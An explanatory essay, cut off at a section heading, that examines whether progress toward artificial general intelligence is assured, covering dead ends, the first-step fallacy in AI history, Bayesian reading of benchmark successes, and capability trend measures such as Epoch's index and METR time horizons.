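# Is Progress Toward General Intelligence Guaranteed? Path Dependence and Dead Ends in AI Research

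## What it would mean for progress to be guaranteed

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. Historians usually date the field to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been one of its central aims ever since. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", at no greater cost than a human. A collection of narrower programs that could do this together would count.

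AI systems have gained abilities quickly since about 2012, and some people conclude that general intelligence will arrive given enough time and money. Others see research as a search through possible methods, which can stall or continue for years in the wrong direction. The two sides often argue about different claims, partly because "guaranteed" and "general intelligence" can each mean several things.

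### How today's systems came about

A neural network, an idea from the 1950s, is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Networks with several layers of units could solve harder problems than networks with one, but for years nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation solved this by correcting each parameter in proportion to its share of the error. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, dates modern deep learning to 2010.

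The transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw on information from the others, followed in 2017. It made possible the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns by predicting text. From about 2020 laboratories relied on scaling, improving models with more computation, data and parameters while keeping largely the same method. They then made increasing use of reinforcement learning, a much older technique in which a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and training makes the steps behind good results more likely. Chatbots trained this way on human ratings reached the public in 2022, and by 2024 models were also working through problems at length before answering. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers.

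### The ladder view and the discovery view

On the ladder view, each advance is a rung toward general intelligence, so continued effort will reach it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in an essay that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised. He advised readers to "trust the trendlines" because deep learning had improved steadily for a decade and models had soon passed each limit that sceptics named. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the view more carefully in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, but that the continuation "is not certain". Most of the dispute is about whether progress will continue in this way.

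On the discovery view, progress needs separate discoveries whose number, order and difficulty nobody knows beforehand. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that general intelligence requires discoveries that "have not yet been made and may never be made". He illustrates this with an old puzzle. A checkerboard has 32 red and 32 black squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares. If the red squares at two opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

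No arrangement of dominoes can cover the board, because every domino covers one red square and one black, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black. A solver who tries one arrangement after another can still place 30 dominoes, with two squares left over, and seem close to succeeding. Noticing the colours gives the answer at once, for larger checkerboards as well, but laying more dominoes may not bring the solver any closer to noticing them. Roitblat thinks general intelligence is a similar problem, in which no running score measures how near the solution is.

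He allows that general intelligence may be only a small step away once the necessary insights exist. The discovery view is therefore compatible with either an early or a late arrival, but it rules out predicting the date by extrapolating a trend.

Later results undercut one part of Roitblat's case, his 2025 claim that the models of the time could not solve insight problems with no known answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, lists mathematical work that AI systems have since produced, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of manuscripts, many of them computer-checkable. Roitblat could still reply that a proof has a definite test of success and that nobody has such a test for general intelligence.

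There is also evidence that small steps add up. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute this more to many incremental changes than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But these figures describe reaching a known score with less computation, so they don't show whether an ability that no machine yet has will arrive the same way.

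Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another laboratory, thinks each view has fitted a different period. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November 2025, he said companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, since more data and computation will bring *something*. Companies have no such assurance with research. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". Researchers also differ over nearer goals. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some saw a fairly clear, continuous path to automating AI research, while others saw large obstacles, which one participant described as a "quantum leap".

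### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that general intelligence is guaranteed may be making any of four claims:

1. General intelligence is possible: some machine could have it.
2. It is reachable from the present approach.
3. Research will reach it, by some approach or other.
4. Research will reach it by a given date.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Roitblat, for example, grants that general intelligence may be achievable but denies that current models can become generally intelligent. These views are consistent because a machine can be possible even if a particular method can't produce it.

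Researchers might also never reach a goal that their present approach could reach. Suppose existing methods could produce general intelligence, but only with a million times more effective computation, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the programs running on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding the product, 11.25, down to 10. At tenfold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes six years. If spending stops rising, the other two factors multiply to 4.5, and the increase takes a little over nine years. If growth ends after a thousandfold increase, general intelligence is never built, even though existing methods could have produced it. The millionfold requirement is invented for this example, and nobody knows the true figure.

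We could be certain that research will eventually produce AGI without knowing when. Davidson's model, which left out evidence about how far AI had come, started with only a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, but still estimated about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly lists separate assumptions about the course of progress and its timing. It assumes that developers will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, that capability will not jump sharply without a jump in inputs, and that the timeline remains unclear. The plan adopts all three as planning assumptions, which are much weaker than guarantees.

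However, the claims do not simply follow from one another. Research could reach general intelligence even if the present approach cannot, and it could do so soon. In his essay, Alexander argues against the common inference from "LLMs can never be AGI" to "AGI is far off", because the conclusion also requires that a replacement would take a long time to find. An argument against LLMs therefore bears directly on the second claim and only indirectly on the others.

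Even the second claim is ambiguous until someone says how wide "the present approach" is. An approach is a family of methods that share core assumptions, and people can define that family broadly or narrowly, so two people who expect the same machine could disagree about whether it would count as a success of the present approach or a replacement for it. Alexander compares approaches to branches of an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor today's LLMs and a future AGI would share. On his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects the first AGIs may come from within deep learning but outside LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for AGI as it stands, but they count additions such as continual learning, in which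 a model keeps learning after its release, as evolutions of the paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture.

### Whether the destination is agreed

All four claims assume that people know what they are trying to reach. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They write that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus" over a goal that researchers understand in very different ways.

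Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. OpenAI's 2018 definition describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft that tied AGI to at least $100 billion in profits. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, looks for the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, while Genewein and colleagues require only roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. A system that earned $100 billion in profits from office work but learned new skills poorly would satisfy the reported agreement and fail Chollet's test. One that matched every human at ten times the cost would be too expensive to meet Davidson's definition.

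If the objection is right, "toward" has no fixed meaning either, because the same year's work can bring the field closer to one of these goals and no closer to another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not put it in those words, but it follows from the objection. A forecast of AGI therefore predicts little unless it defines the term.

They also consider the reply that AGI could be defined better, as in a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades systems separately on how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks they cover. They concede that such efforts might reduce the confusion, but they would still drop the goal because a single grand aim crowds out more specific ones and the term invites hype. That is an argument about what researchers ought to pursue, and people can accept it and still ask whether a machine of Davidson's kind will exist. To ask that, they only need to state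 the definition and keep to it. The work doesn't have to wait for a theory either. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the term AGI "overloaded" but allows that progress may occur without a scientific theory of intelligence.

Measuring the distance is harder. Roitblat points out that counting solved problems doesn't work, since a pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number of them. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, but only as an informal guide. This theoretical measure averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. It places all agents on one scale from weak to strong, but nobody can compute it exactly. Genewein and colleagues add that real systems may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

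### Dead ends, local optima, plateaus and detours

Research can fail to advance, or advance to no purpose, in several ways that call for different responses.

A dead end is an approach that cannot reach the goal no matter how far anyone develops it. Such an approach can still make steady progress. A balloon climbs steadily but can never reach the Moon because it needs air to float in, and you could not infer that limit from its altitude during the first hour. A small, proven example in AI is the single-layer neural network, which cannot learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, because no setting of its parameters gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

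A local optimum is a position that no small change improves, although better positions exist elsewhere. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop on the first hilltop, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Escaping requires making a large change or accepting worse results for a while. Unlike a dead end, a local optimum may be escapable within the same approach. The walker is able to climb the mountain, but the rule of only stepping uphill prevents them from reaching it.

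On a plateau, results have stopped improving, but more of the same effort would improve them. Reinforcement learning can produce a small plateau. In the basic method Sutskever describes, a model working on a long task learns nothing until it submits a solution for grading. If the early attempts all fail, the score stays flat, though the next thousand attempts may include the first success.

A detour still reaches the goal, but later than a shorter route would have. Whether something counts as a detour depends on whether we are judging the progress of one approach or of the whole field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. If expert systems could never have led to general intelligence, the approach was a dead end, but it was at most a detour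 for the field, which later moved on.

So a dead end refutes only the claim that general intelligence is reachable from the present approach. The claim that research will get there by some approach can still be true if people can recognise the dead end and have the means to leave it, though they will get there later. Dead ends are hard to recognise. Before backpropagation, multi-layer networks could easily have been mistaken for one, though the problem was the lack of a training method. A flat curve on a benchmark also looks the same whether the remedy is more effort or a new idea. Progress can also stop through a deliberate pause, imposed by law or chosen by a laboratory, which depends on people's choices rather than on what their methods can do.

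## The first-step fallacy

When a program does something no machine could do before, even clumsily, people infer that more work of the same kind will lead to general intelligence. Critics have objected to this inference for nearly as long as AI research has existed. They call it the first-step fallacy, because limited success at the start of a path does not show that the path leads to the goal.

### From machine translation to language models

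Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, reached the idea through disappointment in his own field. He organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, but later concluded that machines could not produce high-quality translations. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his explanation of the early optimism. Researchers made considerable progress in the first year and felt that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

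Bar-Hillel then generalised the lesson. As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) paraphrases him, going from being unable to do a task to doing it poorly is usually a much smaller step for a machine than going from doing it poorly to getting it right. People who watch a first demonstration tend to assume that the rest will only take time.

He also doubted whether some apparent first steps were steps at all. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program that would reason from everyday facts, using the example of planning a trip from a desk to an airport. In the printed discussion, Bar-Hillel objected that the plan left out the time, the distance and the option of calling a taxi. He argued that a sound version would be many orders of magnitude more complex, and he was not persuaded that "even the first step in bridging this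 gap" had been taken. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example, so solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. They disagreed about whether a toy problem contained enough of the real difficulty for solving it to count as a step.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned the complaint into a criticism of the whole field. In 1965 he described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". One of his examples was a chess program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented in 1958, before they had fully debugged it. They had already predicted that a computer would prove an important theorem and compose serious music within ten years. Based on their work on logic and chess, they now added that this would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960 a ten-year-old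 novice beat the chess program in 35 moves.

Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 definition. The fallacy is to believe that the field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the beginning, so even a trivial improvement to a program brings AI closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

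Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists four fallacies that she thinks make AI forecasts overconfident. The first is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. In her examples, commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as "the first step of an AI revolution", IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3, an early LLM, was called a "step toward general intelligence". Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks such successes do not bring machines closer to overcoming the main obstacle, common sense.

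Of her examples, GPT-3 was at least a step towards systems much more general than itself, because today's LLMs descend from it. They owe little to Deep Blue or Watson. Critics of LLMs still dispute whether continuing on this path would lead to general intelligence.

### Which premise fails

Written out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system does X.
2. X lies on a continuum with general intelligence.
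3. Continued effort moves the field along that continuum.
4. So the field will reach general intelligence.

A critic can first ask what X really is. At a symposium in October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to argue that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may still play the rest badly. According to Forbes, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced the day before that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong.

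He later went to MIT to play the program himself. It made its opening moves "by the book", each within a second or so. For his tenth move, he chose one no expert would recommend. The program ran for about a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. In that game, X was "plays standard openings" rather than "plays chess well". One game, described by its winner, is weak evidence of the program's overall strength, and the same program had beaten Dreyfus.

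Dreyfus and Mitchell deny that narrow abilities and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Dreyfus makes the stronger claim. He held that digital computers could be programmed for only two of the four types of intelligent activity he identified, so progress on those two would not carry over to the others. Mitchell gives reasons to doubt the continuum without setting a fixed boundary. Expert systems broke down in situations their rules did not cover, and deep-learning systems made unpredictable errors when conditions differed from their training data. A success that depends on narrow conditions may give a more general system little to build on.

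Bar-Hillel's remark about distances is compatible with a continuum, since he denied only that its later stretches are as short as its early ones. Someone who believes in the continuum could accept this and expect a longer wait.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose general intelligence is 100 on some scale of progress, and the field gains 10 points in the first year and half the previous year's gain in each later year. The field would advance every year but never reach 20. The argument must also assume that the gains don't shrink too fast and that the effort lasts long enough. Defenders of the ladder view usually support these assumptions with measured trends, which need their own examination.

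The two cases behind the charge ended differently. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, but Deep Blue beat the champion by searching through possible moves, as the early programs had. Computer translation also became good, but through deep learning, which Mitchell credits with the major advances of the 2010s. So Bar-Hillel was probably right that the translation methods of his time would not succeed, but wrong that the goal was out of reach.

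### Aircraft, rockets and what lies between

People can grant that an approach is powerful and still deny that it leads to general intelligence. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI research to the development of flight. He likens the work that began in 1956 to getting people into the air with balloons, tethered kites and gliders. He likens deep learning to solving the engine's power-to-weight problem, which made powered flight possible. Aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects today's AI to have effects on that scale.

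But Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to winged aircraft would take anyone there, because rockets rely on different principles and equations. We also do not know how hard the equivalent of a rocket will be to build. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have shown convincingly whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about the technology needed for human-level intelligence.

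In a comment printed below the essay, a reader objects to the comparison. Only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, but the reader expects many useful technologies and "interesting fragments of minds" between today's AI and human-level AI. Ignoring them, the reader argues, risks treating the mind as something magical that researchers get all at once or not at all. The reader instead compares AI progress to the chemistry of living things. People once believed that making organic molecules required a vital force, but chemists learned to make them and then gradually built more complex parts of living systems.

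This reply weakens the suggestion that intermediate achievements count for nothing, but it does not show that the present approach leads to general intelligence. The printed comments concede that useful intermediates may encourage people to build "longer ladders" or may turn out to be components of the eventual rocket, so a profitable product could be either.

Brooks's argument has a weakness of its own. We know that wings, like balloons, can't reach the Moon because they need air, but nobody has a comparable fact about deep learning and general intelligence. Brooks himself says we don't know what the necessary technology will look like, so it is hard to be sure it won't be a developed form of what we have. He also admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. The analogy clearly illustrates a dead end with large practical benefits, but it isn't evidence of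 whether deep learning is one.

### Papert's answer to Dreyfus

Slow progress after an early success is the critics' main evidence that a path has been misjudged. Papert (1968) attacked that evidence in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and often insulting memo. Under the heading "Success and Subsequent Stagnation", he argued that stagnation cannot simply be observed, because judging the rate of progress requires distinguishing a difficulty "that puts an entire conception in doubt" from the difficulties that any successful project normally meets. He thought Dreyfus lacked the technical knowledge to tell them apart.

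One of his examples was a robot at MIT with a mechanical arm and an electronic eye. Dreyfus had noted that it took minutes to pick up a block, and that a more flexible arm would need even longer computations. Papert answered that the delay came from the eye. The researchers had chosen a slow type because it made their programs easy to write and change, he said, and slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second. The team had made the robot ten times faster while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but Papert did not consider that significant because the experiment was about algorithms for machine vision, not speed.

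Dreyfus had also contrasted the slow arrival of machines that read print with the rapid progress of the Moon programme. Papert replied that cost had held the machines back, because they had to be cheaper per word than human transcribers, and that the Moon programme had 10,000 times the research budget. He added that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs.

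Papert argued that outsiders saw stagnation in AI because they counted only complete demonstrations, while researchers were turning to technical problems. He compared this to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, but a later metallurgist could make a fundamental contribution without being able to build one. Brooks and Papert use the history of aviation to make different points, and both can be right. Specialised work that looks like a stall may be real progress, but that progress may still not lead to general intelligence.

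Papert also asked which of four kinds of barrier had stopped the early programs. Turing barriers are limits on what any finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from gaps in present knowledge, economic barriers from lack of money, and people barriers from a shortage of talented researchers. He said Dreyfus saw a Turing barrier, but Papert thought the main constraints were money and people. In his view, intelligence emerges from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be big. He pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

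The point about capacity looks right in hindsight, since deep learning worked partly because of much larger computers. But it also limits what Papert could claim for his own side, because it implies that the successes of small programs, like their failures, are weak evidence.

The most quoted exchange was about chess. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Dreyfus accepted the program as a significant development, his way of locating the limits of computers had already failed once. Otherwise, Papert argued, the limits might lie beyond most human performance, in which case they would be no reason to call researchers deluded.

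Dreyfus wrongly put chess and Go in a class of activity that he thought digital computers could not be programmed to perform. Computers have since beaten the best human players at both. He was much closer to the truth about the immediate prospects of the research he criticised, since the symbolic approach later stalled. Even then, Dreyfus wrote in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that its failure "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible".

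Papert's answer also leaves a gap, because treating every delay as part of the normal route means that delays can never be evidence against the approach. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had built the first mechanical translation dictionary, described the impasse fairly in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that slow progress might be a sign of "impenetrable barriers" or a normal part of the way to eventual success. He thought new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology might someday settle the question.

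### How much a success should change our minds

We can make the dispute more precise by treating a success as evidence. Suppose researchers are following a route that, given what we know so far, has a 20% chance of being good, meaning that it can reach general intelligence. Otherwise it is a dead end. Their system now passes an impressive test. How confident should we be that the route is good?

That depends on how often good routes and dead ends each pass the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 such routes are good, the other 80 are dead ends, and good routes pass 90% of the time.

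| How often dead ends pass | Good routes that pass | Dead ends that pass | Chance that a passing route is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 48 | 18 of 66, or 27% |
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 18 of 26, or 69% |

The system's performance is the same in both rows, but the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first and 9 in the second. This ratio is the chance of passing if the route is good divided by the chance of passing if it is a dead end. To update, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1.5 to 4 in the first case and 9 to 4 in the second.

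The fallacy is to ignore how often dead ends pass the same test. Someone who is impressed by a success without asking this is in effect assuming that dead ends almost never pass.

However, pointing out the fallacy does not show that a route is bad. Success raised our confidence in both rows, as it will whenever good routes pass more often than dead ends. If dead ends pass just as often, our confidence stays at 20%. To justify a lower figure, a critic needs separate evidence, such as a proof that the method can't do something essential, or a failure on a test that good routes usually pass. In the first row, 2 good routes and 32 dead ends fail, so a route that failed would have about a 6% chance of being good.

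Roitblat makes a stricter objection. A system may pass a test by a method that works only for that test, so inferring a general method from the result commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The faulty argument is that a generally intelligent system would pass, this system passed, and therefore it is generally intelligent. Roitblat is right that this is deductively invalid. But scientists support theories in much the same way, by checking predictions that might have failed, and a successful prediction is strong support if it would probably have failed were the theory false.

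Experts can badly misjudge how likely a dead-end approach is to produce an impressive result, as they did with chess. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field in which the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". They assumed that a machine without general intelligence would hardly ever play great chess. But a program could do so by searching a tree of moves and countermoves, a method that was of little use for other kinds of thinking.

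Bar-Hillel's odd tenth move was a better test, at least for the narrower question of whether the program could play chess. A program that merely repeats stored openings will match a good player as long as the game stays within them, so nine standard moves are weak evidence that it can play. Unlike a good player, it will usually fail once the game leaves those openings.

The same issue arises in testing LLMs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports François Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, which models can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Mitchell adds that models can learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that people overrate the results because benchmarks have names like "reading comprehension". Both are reasons to think that systems built on dead-end approaches often pass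 the tests. Defenders of LLMs can point to success on tasks the models have not seen. Bubeck and colleagues based their claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence on its success with novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The more novel the problems are, the less likely a system is to solve them with stored skill alone, which is why the two sides argue so much about what was in the training data.

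Many weak successes can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Four independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the 20% to about 56%. If the four tests measure the same thing, so that any system that passes one passes them all, the figure stays at 27%. Steve Newman illustrates this in *The AI Progress Paradox*. A tennis player who wins all four major tournaments is impressive, but nobody concludes that the player will soon win the Tour de France.

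When Newman wrote this in 2023, he thought the achievements of LLMs were alike in a similar way, because the tasks needed neither job-specific background knowledge nor long revision. That no longer fairly describes what LLMs can do, but it is still worth asking how many separate kinds of success there have been. No one can answer this with real frequencies, because AI has had only a few major approaches and people judged each by different tests.

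### Why the remaining work can seem to grow

Another difficulty with the continuum in the original argument is that nobody knows its length, and estimates change as work proceeds. Newman argues that some problems become visible only gradually, because researchers have to solve one part before they can see the next. He calls it a paradox that progress on such a problem can make it look bigger.

Newman's main example is the self-driving car. Engineers can't learn about windblown rubbish until the car can stay in its lane, and they can't learn about fire engines and police directing traffic until it has dealt with rubbish for enough miles. He thinks nobody foresaw some of the difficulties, such as people putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to confuse them, or a car driving into wet concrete. A 2007 race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA had made the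 technology look close. By 2023, cars with nobody at the wheel had covered millions of miles, but Newman still judged the technology unready.

Suppose a team lists 100 subtasks, solves 30 of them, and discovers 50 more along the way. It now has 120 left, more than when it started, and it has completed 20% of the known work rather than the 30% it expected. The 50 new subtasks were always part of the work, so the true amount remaining has fallen by 30 even though the estimate has risen. A growing list is therefore no sign of a dead end, although it is a good reason to distrust the original schedule. New subtasks can also stop appearing. Driverless taxis, for example, have since become a commercial service in several American cities.

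Newman uses the same idea to explain why people keep changing their minds about what counts as intelligence. Before GPT-4, he writes, almost anyone would have said that a top score on a school-leaving biology exam required substantial reasoning. He concluded from GPT-4's result that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough. As in the earlier example, he learned that dead ends pass this test more often than he had thought, which is a good reason to revise the estimate.

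Papert had already complained about the abuse of this move. A critic can say that a chess program is not intelligent because it did not learn, then that it learned only under special conditions, and so on, "always demanding one more line of proof". If a critic revises the estimate after every success, no evidence can count. Both sides can guard against this by writing down, before the result is known, how likely they think it is that a dead-end approach would pass the test.

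## What steady capability trends show

Defenders of the ladder view now have much better evidence than the single early success behind the first-step fallacy. On broad measures, the best AI systems have improved steadily for years, even as methods changed and people repeatedly claimed that progress was about to stop.

### One number from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can show a long trend. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly every question right, researchers introduce a harder test, and scores on the new test aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid this problem. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for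 each model.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project with researchers at Google DeepMind. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The fitting procedure then picks the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

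Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. Its capability is then 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 2.2 units above A's. The formula predicts that B would score about 99% on the easy benchmark. Two models' capabilities can therefore be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, provided that other models took both.

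Epoch sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, as Globaia notes beside its own chart of the index.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score in that data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026.

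Epoch fitted its trend line to models released up to June, and the line gives 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 167. The line was about right, but the test was easy to pass because the 90% interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8, and a model no better than Fable 5 would also have fallen inside it.

### Whether the number measures one ability

Epoch AI reports that the index predicts benchmark scores well, which is possible only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single underlying ability could explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that one exists.

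Psychologists had the same argument about people a century ago. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between test scores with a single general factor. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many separate abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Correlations alone can't show who was right.

Developers usually train newer AI models on more kinds of task, with more data and computation. Scores on different tests would therefore rise together even if the abilities they measure were unrelated, much as children's shoe sizes rise with their vocabularies. The common factor behind the scores might then be how much work a developer has put in, which tells us little about how a model would do on a task that nobody has trained it for.

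Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue against treating benchmark scores as signs of a single trait. They compared the same models' scores on the ARC puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that a higher score on one often did not mean a higher score on the other. Rankings also changed between question answering, extracting names from text and a coding test. With so few benchmarks, the comparison shows that a single factor leaves a good deal unexplained, but not that no such factor exists. A strong common factor would support the ladder view but wouldn't be enough to establish it, since it would describe only the tasks that people have tested.

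### Capability in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against human time and found the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's post of the same title reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

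*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post on METR's revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

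The most recent values are also the least certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR cannot measure the limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy and regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had.

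METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

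How steady such a trend looks depends partly on the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth around 2024 may have occurred because the best models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range at about that time.

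Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem affects every measure. To say that progress is steady or accelerating, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He argues that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 3, progress looks constant, but if we square the scores to get 1, 4 and 9, it seems to accelerate, even though the models rank in the same order. If Lewis is right, later models are still better, which is the most important fact for the ladder view, but a straight trend line doesn't show that progress is steady.

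### Computation, data and algorithms

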